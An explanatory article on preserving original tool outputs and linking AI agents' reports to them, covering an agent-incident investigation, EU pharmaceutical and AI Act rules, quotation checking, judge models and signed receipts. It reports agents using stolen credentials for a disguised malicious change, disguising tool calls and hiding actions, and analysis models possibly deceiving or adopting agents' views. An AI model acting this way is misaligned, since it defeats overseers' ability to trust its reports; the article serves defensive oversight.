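Models therefore did most of the analysis. The investigators gave the material to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for patterns and selected a small number of passages, often dividing the work among several layers of subagents. The investigators read selected passages with the related messages and spot-checked the agents' conclusions where they could, but this was difficult because the passages made little sense without their context and the analysis itself ran to well over a thousand pages. For some of the episodes they describe, the investigators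 could not read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

They give three reasons to treat this reliance on models as a limitation:

- Errors: one analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- Bias: the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.
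- Deception: other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

In one example of the bias, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then reviewed the episode and said the first might have overstated its seriousness.

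Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. This is good evidence that people sometimes have to rely on summaries they can't fully check.

The originals were essential even though people read very little of them. The investigators could recognise the misleading summary because they could compare it with the transcript. They also looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and from this estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message activity. When OpenAI gave them more data, they substantially revised their findings. They could have done none of this with only the agents' own accounts, and some of those agents had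 been trying to disguise what they did.

The 300-trial calculation is also more useful for random sampling than for testing a model in advance, because later changes to the model or its inputs cannot affect claims that are already written. Suppose a report contains 50,000 claims about stored tool outputs, and a reviewer compares 300 of them, chosen at random, with their originals and finds no errors. The error rate across all 50,000 is then below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Up to about 500 claims might still be wrong, so the reviewer should also read the originals behind any claim that an important decision depends on.

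The original transcripts also had faults. They gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed these and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also estimate that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one tool call that an agent had deliberately disguised as something else, though the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. A stored transcript is weaker evidence if the agent could influence its contents, though the same is true of the agent's own summary.

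### Originals that a team must not keep

Tool output can contain a password, a patient's name or a customer's address. A security policy may forbid a team from storing the password, and data protection law may limit how long the team can keep the personal details. A paraphrase can then look like the better record because it leaves these details out. An agent could write, "The configuration file contains a database password," and the team could keep that sentence and delete the file's text.

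As this objection shows, a duty to delete can outweigh the duty to keep every original. But the agent's sentence still lacks information that the original contained. The team has a documented reason for accepting it as a substitute, much as a study sponsor may have to accept summary statistics from an MRI operator.

The objection also rarely applies to a whole output. If one line in 9,000 contains a password, a program can replace the password with a marker and keep everything else. A paraphrase would discard nearly all of the harmless lines too, and it may still include the password, since the model has read it.

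An original can be kept confidential without being destroyed. The METR investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. Public readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals, but they can tell from the brackets which words are the agents' own. OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts, can check them.

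### The European draft on language models

European regulators' July 2025 draft of Annex 22 would restrict much more than paraphrases. Under the draft, firms should not use generative AI or large language models in critical manufacturing applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Firms could use them elsewhere if qualified staff were responsible for checking that the outputs were suitable.

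The draft does not mention paraphrases of tool output, but replacing an original record with a model's restatement would almost certainly have a direct impact on data integrity, so the restriction would cover it. Using a model to summarise records that the firm still keeps is harder to classify. It might be non-critical if the summary only helped staff find things in a long file, but not if they relied on it to release a batch.

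Another clause in the draft, headed "No decrease", would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If a paraphrase replaced a saved file, the model would have to be as accurate as file storage, which almost never changes a byte. If the paraphrase replaced an employee's summary, the model would have to be as accurate as the employee. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate, so they would not know what standard to set.

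Under the draft, a firm that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision also has to define that person's responsibility, monitor their performance and keep records of the process. For critical work, the person may have to review every output. Bhandari thinks firms will find managing human review harder than testing software, because few have practice in showing that a person reviews consistently.

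Drapeau would test the person and the model together. He compares this to a test of sterile filling, in which operators run the full process with a growth medium instead of the medicine, so that people, equipment and room pass or fail as a unit. For AI, a firm could test whether a particular reviewer, using a particular version of a system for one task, notices a materially altered fact under realistic time pressure. An altered fact can look plausible, so a reviewer of an agent's paraphrase could pass such a test only with access to the original.

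Under paragraph 4.24 of the draft Chapter 4 from PIC/S and the EU inspectors, the firm remains responsible, so a manufacturer could not excuse a false record by blaming the model or its supplier. The paragraph is written on the assumption that firms will have records made with AI, but it doesn't treat those records as copies. Under paragraph 4.12, firms should keep derived data traceable enough to reconstruct all the processing behind them. A figure that an agent worked out from a tool's output is derived data, and nobody could reconstruct it if the firm had deleted the output.

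In the United States, the FDA has taken a similar position on responsibility. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to create specifications, procedures and production records. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the letter required an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. It also raises the questions of how much review is enough and whether firms may review less as their tools prove more reliable. Even in a light review, someone checking an agent's restatement of tool output needs something to compare it with.

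The European restriction may change. The draft annex drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes of a February meeting (EMA, 2026). At that meeting, industry associations asked regulators to consider allowing language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position and passed the request to the people revising the annex.

EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group met in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations for all six topics, including validation, human oversight and the limits of risk-based controls.

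EMA's questions for the workshop are more open than the draft. On its workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked how far guardrails (checks and limits built around a model) can reliably prevent or detect fabricated data, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether any critical decisions are beyond what guardrails and human oversight, in any combination, can make safe enough. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that regulators are reconsidering the ban, though he presents this as his own reading.

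In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. By 16 June, it had moved the date to early 2027, according to the *Final Minutes* (2026) of a data steering group it runs with the national agencies. The annex was still a draft in early November, so the 2025 wording is not yet binding.

### Whether risk should decide

The dispute over Annex 22 is partly about whether regulators should prohibit a use outright or let firms assess its risk. Teams face the same choice with paraphrases. They can rule that a paraphrase may never replace the original, or they can allow it when an error is unlikely, would do little harm, or would be noticed in time.

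The regulators' own practice supports the risk-based view. MHRA and PIC/S both expect effort in proportion to how critical the data are, and both allow a firm to justify keeping less in some cases. An agent that tidies a folder may produce hundreds of outputs that nobody will ever need. Keeping them all for years would cost money and accumulate personal data, and a team required to do so would probably stop complying.

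One argument for the categorical view is that a team has to assess the risk before it knows what a later reader will ask. In the release check, the condition about paying for extended support might have seemed too minor to keep. Another argument is that the people who assess the risk may also be the ones whose mistakes the original would reveal, and a fixed rule leaves them less room to decide in their own favour.

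Deleting the original also makes errors in a paraphrase very hard to detect, and the team can no longer measure how often they occur. In its questions for the workshop, EMA drew attention to areas where faults are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. Keeping the original usually takes little storage. The 9,000 lines of test output come to about half a megabyte, so a thousand such outputs would take up half a gigabyte.

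A sound risk assessment will therefore usually lead to the same conclusion as the categorical rule for any output that supports an important decision. The assessment is more useful for deciding how long to keep each output and how many of the agent's statements to check. A team might reasonably keep the outputs behind a release for several years and those from tidying a folder for a week. After that, only the agent's summary of the tidying would remain. The team should label it as a summary and record when it deleted the originals, or someone who finds it later may mistake it for the original output.

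## How to keep tool outputs and tie reports to them

Saving a tool's output is of little use to a reader who can't find it from the report. A working system must also link each sentence of the report to the stored passage that supports it, and ordinary software can do most of this.

### From tool call to report

1. The harness runs the tool and writes the returned bytes to a store before it passes anything to the model.
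2. It adds the exact command, query or web address, the start and end times, the exit code, the versions of the tool and of the code under test, an identifier for the run, and a hash. If it shortens or converts the output, it stores the text shown to the model as well.
3. It gives the item a short label, such as A, and numbers the lines that the model will see.
4. The model writes the report in its own words. Where it wants to quote, it writes a reference, such as "A, line 9000", and not the quotation itself.
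5. Ordinary software looks up the line and inserts it, in a style that shows it is a quotation.
6. A checker confirms that each reference leads to a real passage in an item from this run, that the item's hash still matches, and that no factual sentence lacks a reference.
7. A reader who clicks on the reference sees the stored output, open at that line, with its metadata.

The harness has to store tool outputs where the agent can't change them. An agent that can run commands can often edit any file its user account owns, so the harness should write the records under a different account or send each one to another machine. It can also put the hash of the previous record in each new one, so that a missing record breaks the chain of hashes. Someone with full access could rebuild the chain, so the team should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

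The labels also help with compaction. A summary may drop the 9,000 lines of test output but keep the label A, and the harness can offer a tool that returns chosen lines from the store. The agent can then read the original output instead of rerunning a flaky test that might give a different result.

Step 5 removes a common source of error because the model never retypes the quotation. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, credits this pattern to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting. Willison notes that it used to need complex code, but some model providers now supply it. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the company's software extracts the cited text from documents the developer supplied, which guarantees that each citation points to a real place in them. A team could supply its stored tool outputs as the documents. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee that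 every field in a structured answer will have a citation, and it tells developers to check for this themselves.

### The release check, rewritten

In the release check, the harness would store the test output as A, the query result as B and the supplier's page as C. The agent also needs a fourth item. No row in the query result contains the fact that 20 requests were slow, so the agent has to run a short program that counts the rows, and the harness stores the program and its output as D. With invented test names and line numbers, the report might look like this:

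| The agent's words | Passage inserted by software | Where it opens |
|---|---|---|
| The test run failed. | "412 passed, 3 failed, 9 skipped" | A, line 9000, with exit code 1 |
| All three failures involve refunds. The run contains no earlier results for these tests, so it is unclear whether they are flaky. | "FAILED refund_partial", "FAILED refund_twice", "FAILED refund_currency" | A, lines 4211–4213 |
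| Most requests were fast, but 1 in 50 took five seconds. | "100 ms: 980", "5000 ms: 20" | D, lines 1–2, calculated from B |
| The support date depends on a paid contract. It is unclear from the instructions whether the team has one. | "Supported until 31 March 2027 for customers with paid extended support." | C, line 48, with the address and time of the request |

The nine skipped tests now appear because the software inserts whole lines. If the agent could quote any fragment, it could quote only "412 passed". The phrase "known flaky" no longer appears because no stored passage contains it. The agent could still offer it as a judgement, but the report would have to label it as one.

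Some true statements have no passage to quote. If the agent writes that a log contains no errors, it should cite the search it ran and the stored, empty result. A reader can then see what the agent searched for, which matters if it looked for "error" and the program labels its errors "FATAL".

When a tool's output has a predictable format, a team can have software print the command, exit code and totals at the top of every report so that the agent can't leave them out.

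### Matching quotations exactly

A program can check a quotation by comparing characters, and this check should almost never be wrong within a closed store. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested a system that links each claim to an exact passage, its hash and the run that produced it. They damaged valid records in nine ways, such as changing a quotation, shifting its position or reordering events, and the checker rejected all 144 damaged records.

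It also accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had designed to fool its test of meaning, which only counted shared words. A claim passes that test if at least half of its words of two or more characters occur in the passage. The false claim "3 tests passed and 412 failed" would pass against the totals line from the release check, because three of its five countable words ("passed", "412" and "failed") appear in that line.

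A genuine quotation can also be attached to the wrong sentence. When Hu and colleagues moved valid records from one claim to another, a system that kept its citations and its log separately detected only 18 per cent of the swaps. Adding a shared run identifier raised this to 23 per cent. Their system, which computes one hash over the claim, its position in the report, the passage and the run, detected 99 per cent. A team that builds the checker in step 6 should therefore store the sentence along with its reference.

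Checking whether a cited source exists is much harder on the open web than in a harness's own records. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that automatic verification of scholarly citations agreed with human labels on only 46 per cent of a hand-checked sample, partly because the program could not distinguish an invented work from a real one missing from its databases. A harness that stored every tool output avoids this problem for those outputs because its list of them is complete.

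An exact quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and to follow each claim with a short, word-for-word quotation. A program checked that the quotations were genuine, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 per cent.

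In most of the failures, the quotation supported part of the claim but left out a detail, much as "supported until March 2027" leaves out the contract. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims from Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1 per cent. So the evidence was usually available, but the model had quoted too little of it. Having software insert the quotations would have helped Claude Haiku 4.5 more, since 31 per cent of its quotations failed the check.

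### Using a second model as a judge

A program that compares characters can't check whether "1 in 50 took five seconds" follows from two lines of counts. A second language model can read the claim and the passage and try to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*. They planted errors in about 60 per cent of the claims in a long report on many subjects, then had eight models judge 624 pairs of claims and sources. The models caught most of the planted errors, from about 86 per cent of the subtlest, such as half-truths, to nearly all of the direct negations. Their main fault was rejecting between 18 and 47 per cent of the claims that the sources supported.

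Suppose a report has 100 claims and the sources support 80 of them. At those rates, a judge would wrongly flag between about 14 and 38 of the 80. It might also miss two or three of the 20 unsupported claims if those were half-truths. These rates are only a rough guide to ordinary reports, because they come from a single, deliberately difficult document and two of the judges had helped produce the reference labels.

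More expensive judges were not reliably better. Leung and colleagues could not distinguish the models statistically on factual support, although the cost per decision varied by a factor of 49. Disagreement between judges may be more useful than price. The six models that helped label the data disagreed about factual support in 115 of the 624 pairs, and a team could send such cases to a person.

Other studies report closer agreement with people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one human annotator on 90.2 per cent of claims and with another on 95.0 per cent. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Its judge scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on five classification tasks, while the judges in the study by Leung and colleagues scored between 0.58 and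 0.70 on factual support. The difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the models, because *Verified Misguidance* used GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model.

Hu and colleagues compared a language model with fixed rules that check for conflicting numbers and names, and for contradictions. On kinds of error not used in developing either one, the model accepted 12.5 per cent of unsupported claims and the rules accepted 9.4 per cent. Each rejected roughly 15 per cent of supported claims. Tool outputs are full of numbers, so a team might reasonably begin with the rules.

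Both kinds of check start from the claims in the report, so neither can detect an omission. A judge may also miss a claim that is in the report. Long sentences often contain several claims, and the program that usually splits them before the judge sees them may drop some. In *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers this way, two law-trained annotators checked the judge's verdicts, but they worked from the program's list of claims and so could not find any that it had dropped. The study also describes claims that something is absent as a known difficulty.

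An exact-match check is reliable enough to block a report automatically, but a judge's verdict is better used to decide which sentences a person should read first.

### Logging standards and archive formats

A team can take some of this from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does and has conventions for AI agents. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the record of a tool call (a "span") includes the name of the operation and, preferably, the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so by default the log records that a tool ran but not what it returned. The record in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* also has no result, and its developer guide, *Inside the LLM Call*, confirms that developers must opt in to record full content.

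This default is reasonable because, as OpenTelemetry notes, content is often large and may be sensitive. For production systems where that is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and recording a reference on the span, which is close to the design above. But the conventions don't define a common way to write such a reference, and three details could cause unexpected problems for a team that relies on them.

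- The field for a tool's result applies only if the call succeeded. A test command that ends with exit code 1 might leave an error type and no output.
- The function that uploads content to outside storage receives the model's inputs and outputs. It would therefore save the shown text, which may be shorter than the returned bytes.
- The software that creates the records may offer a setting that shortens individual messages.

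The conventions are also still changing. Datadog (2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, and TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, calls them "not a finished schema".

Frameworks for testing AI systems keep fuller logs, since researchers need to see why a model failed. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, writes a file for each evaluation with the messages, tool calls and scores. The file is convenient for a reviewer, but its format doesn't prevent the people who ran the test from editing it.

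WARC is the standard format for archiving web pages. A WARC file can contain the request, the server's full response with its headers, the time, and a hash of the content. If a script loads part of the page after that response, the archiving program has to run the script to capture that part. A team also needs a tool that gives the harness the server's response, because the harness can't archive the page if the tool returns only a second model's answer about it.

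A team can use a trusted timestamp to show that it didn't create a file later than it claims. The team sends the file's hash, not the file itself, to an outside timestamp service, which adds the time and signs both. The signature shows that the file existed by that time, though not how long before. A team with millions of tool calls a day would normally combine each hour's hashes into one and have the service sign the combined hash.

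### Signed receipts

A signed receipt lets a party other than the model vouch for a tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tool creates a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts and the time. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have. The model has to tag each claim in its answer with a receipt and a type, such as direct output or inference, and a program compares each claim with its receipt.

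Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. The system caught 91 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the clean scenarios. It caught 94.2 per cent of invented tool calls, 87.6 per cent of wrong counts and 82.3 per cent of inferences presented as fact. A program should be able to check counts easily once it has found them in a sentence, but Chinese number formats caused some of the misses. If a report uses inserted quotations, the program doesn't have to find the quoted figures in a sentence first.

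These rates may not carry over to real agents, whose errors are likely to be subtler than inserted ones. Basu acknowledges this and lists other gaps: a receipt may miss a misleading paraphrase, a wrong tool result still gets a valid receipt, and anyone who steals the key can forge receipts.

It also appears that someone could change the number of results without invalidating the paper's signature. According to the text, such a change would invalidate it, but the published formula includes only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. A reviewer with the stored output could recount the results, which is another reason to keep the output and not just its hash.

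Basu's signature uses the same key to sign and to check, so any outsider who could check a receipt could also forge one. A public-key signature avoids this because the key used to check it can't be used to create it. Even so, the reviewer has to trust whoever runs the harness. Hu and colleagues likewise assume that the recorder in their own system is honest. If it isn't, the receipts will preserve false records.

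*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service that receives the agent's request should sign the receipt. This would help most when the reviewer doubts the people who run the agent. But the service has to cooperate, and a test command that runs on the team's own machine has no outside party to sign for it. The paper cites several rival proposals, including drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, so teams don't yet have one format they could adopt with confidence.

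| Component | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored output with a hash | These bytes have not changed since the harness stored them | Whether someone replaced both the file and the hash |
| OpenTelemetry record with content switched on | Which tools ran, in what order, and what they returned | Outputs of failed calls, and anything the settings cut |
| Evaluation log | The sequence of messages and calls in a test | Whether anyone edited the file |
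| WARC file | What the server sent in answer to one request | Whether other visitors got the same page |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | Whether the file is genuine or complete |
| Receipt signed by the harness | A holder of the key vouched for this output | Whether that person is honest |
| Receipt signed by the receiving service | The service acknowledged the request | Whether the report describes the result correctly |

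None of these components can show that the tool was right. To find a fault in the tool, someone has to measure the same thing another way, for example by running a few of the tests by hand.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU AI Act's rules on logs cover only "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The provider (Article 19) and the organisation that uses the system (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period.

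These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the change was still a proposal, lists Article 12 among the postponed duties.

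The Act does not mention tool outputs. Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but mostly leaves their content open. For remote biometric identification, however, the logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The legislators specified content for this case but not for others, which suggests that the Act does not generally require other systems to store every output.

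A bare list of events might still not be enough. Suppose an agent screens job applicants and its log reads "14:02, retrieved employment history, no error". If the agent misread an applicant's dates and rejected them, nobody could tell from that line. An organisation that has to monitor how the system operates would struggle to defend such a log. The release check, however, is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so the Act would not require a log of it.

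### Storage and review costs

Suppose a company's agents make 200 tool calls per run, each returning 50 kilobytes, and complete 10,000 runs a day.

200 × 50 KB = 10 MB per run

10 MB × 10,000 = 100 GB per day

100 GB × 180 = 18 TB over 180 days

Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so a company under the AI Act should add a few days to a 180-day retention period. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing 18 TB costs $360 a month, and keeping one run for six months costs about a tenth of a cent. Compressing the text would save space, as would storing identical outputs only once, as long as each call keeps its own metadata. Archiving five web pages of 3 MB each would add 15 MB to every run and bring the total to 45 TB.

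Keeping records for different periods, depending on the work, reduces the total storage. If 1 per cent of runs support a release and the company keeps their records for five years, those records take up about 1.8 TB. Keeping the rest for a week takes another 0.7 TB. The computing time is also negligible. Hu and colleagues needed about two milliseconds to write, check and reload a run's records, compared with 17 seconds to run the agent again.

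Human review is far more expensive. Suppose each report makes ten claims and the outputs support eight of them. At 10,000 reports a day, a judge that wrongly rejects 18 per cent of the supported claims would raise about 14,400 false alarms. Clearing them at one minute each would take 240 hours. A company can afford to store everything and match every quotation, but it has to choose which reports to have checked by a judge and a human reader.

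### Secrets, personal data and copyright

A store of all tool outputs will eventually contain passwords and customer records, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. OpenTelemetry points out that storing the content separately allows separate access rules, so an engineer who needs timings doesn't also see the content. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling access, collecting less data and limiting how long receipts last.

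Software can remove many secrets before it stores anything, because passwords and access keys often follow recognisable patterns. It should replace each secret with a visible mark, such as "[removed: database password, rule 12]", with the date and the rule's version. A reader can then see what kind of information was removed and why. If the software deleted the line without a mark, the stored file would look complete and the later line numbers would shift.

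The harness should also notify the agent explicitly when it has removed a value. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, returning only the marker with the status "ok" often led to dishonest answers.

Redaction changes the file's hash. A team might want to keep the original's hash too, to show that the redacted file came from it, but this can expose the secret. If only a six-digit code was removed, anyone with both the redacted file and the original's hash can use an ordinary computer to try all million possible codes in seconds and find the one that produces that hash. The team should either discard the original's hash or compute it with a secret key, as Basu's receipts do for their signatures.

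Personal data may have to be deleted when a retention period ends or a person successfully requests erasure. This is difficult if copies exist in several backups. One solution is to encrypt each run with its own key and destroy that key to delete the data, which makes every copy unreadable at once. Metadata that identifies nobody can remain, so a reader who follows an old reference finds a note of the deletion instead of a broken link.

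Saving a web page copies someone else's work, so the team needs the copyright holder's permission or a legal exception, such as fair use in the United States. The rules vary between countries, and a website's terms may add their own. A short quotation in a report, or an internal copy that only reviewers can open, is generally easier to justify than an archive that anyone can browse. If the team has to delete a supplier's page, it can usually keep the quoted sentence, the address, the time of the request and the page's hash. If the supplier later disputes the quotation, the team can ask for the page as it was that day and compare its hash with the one on record.
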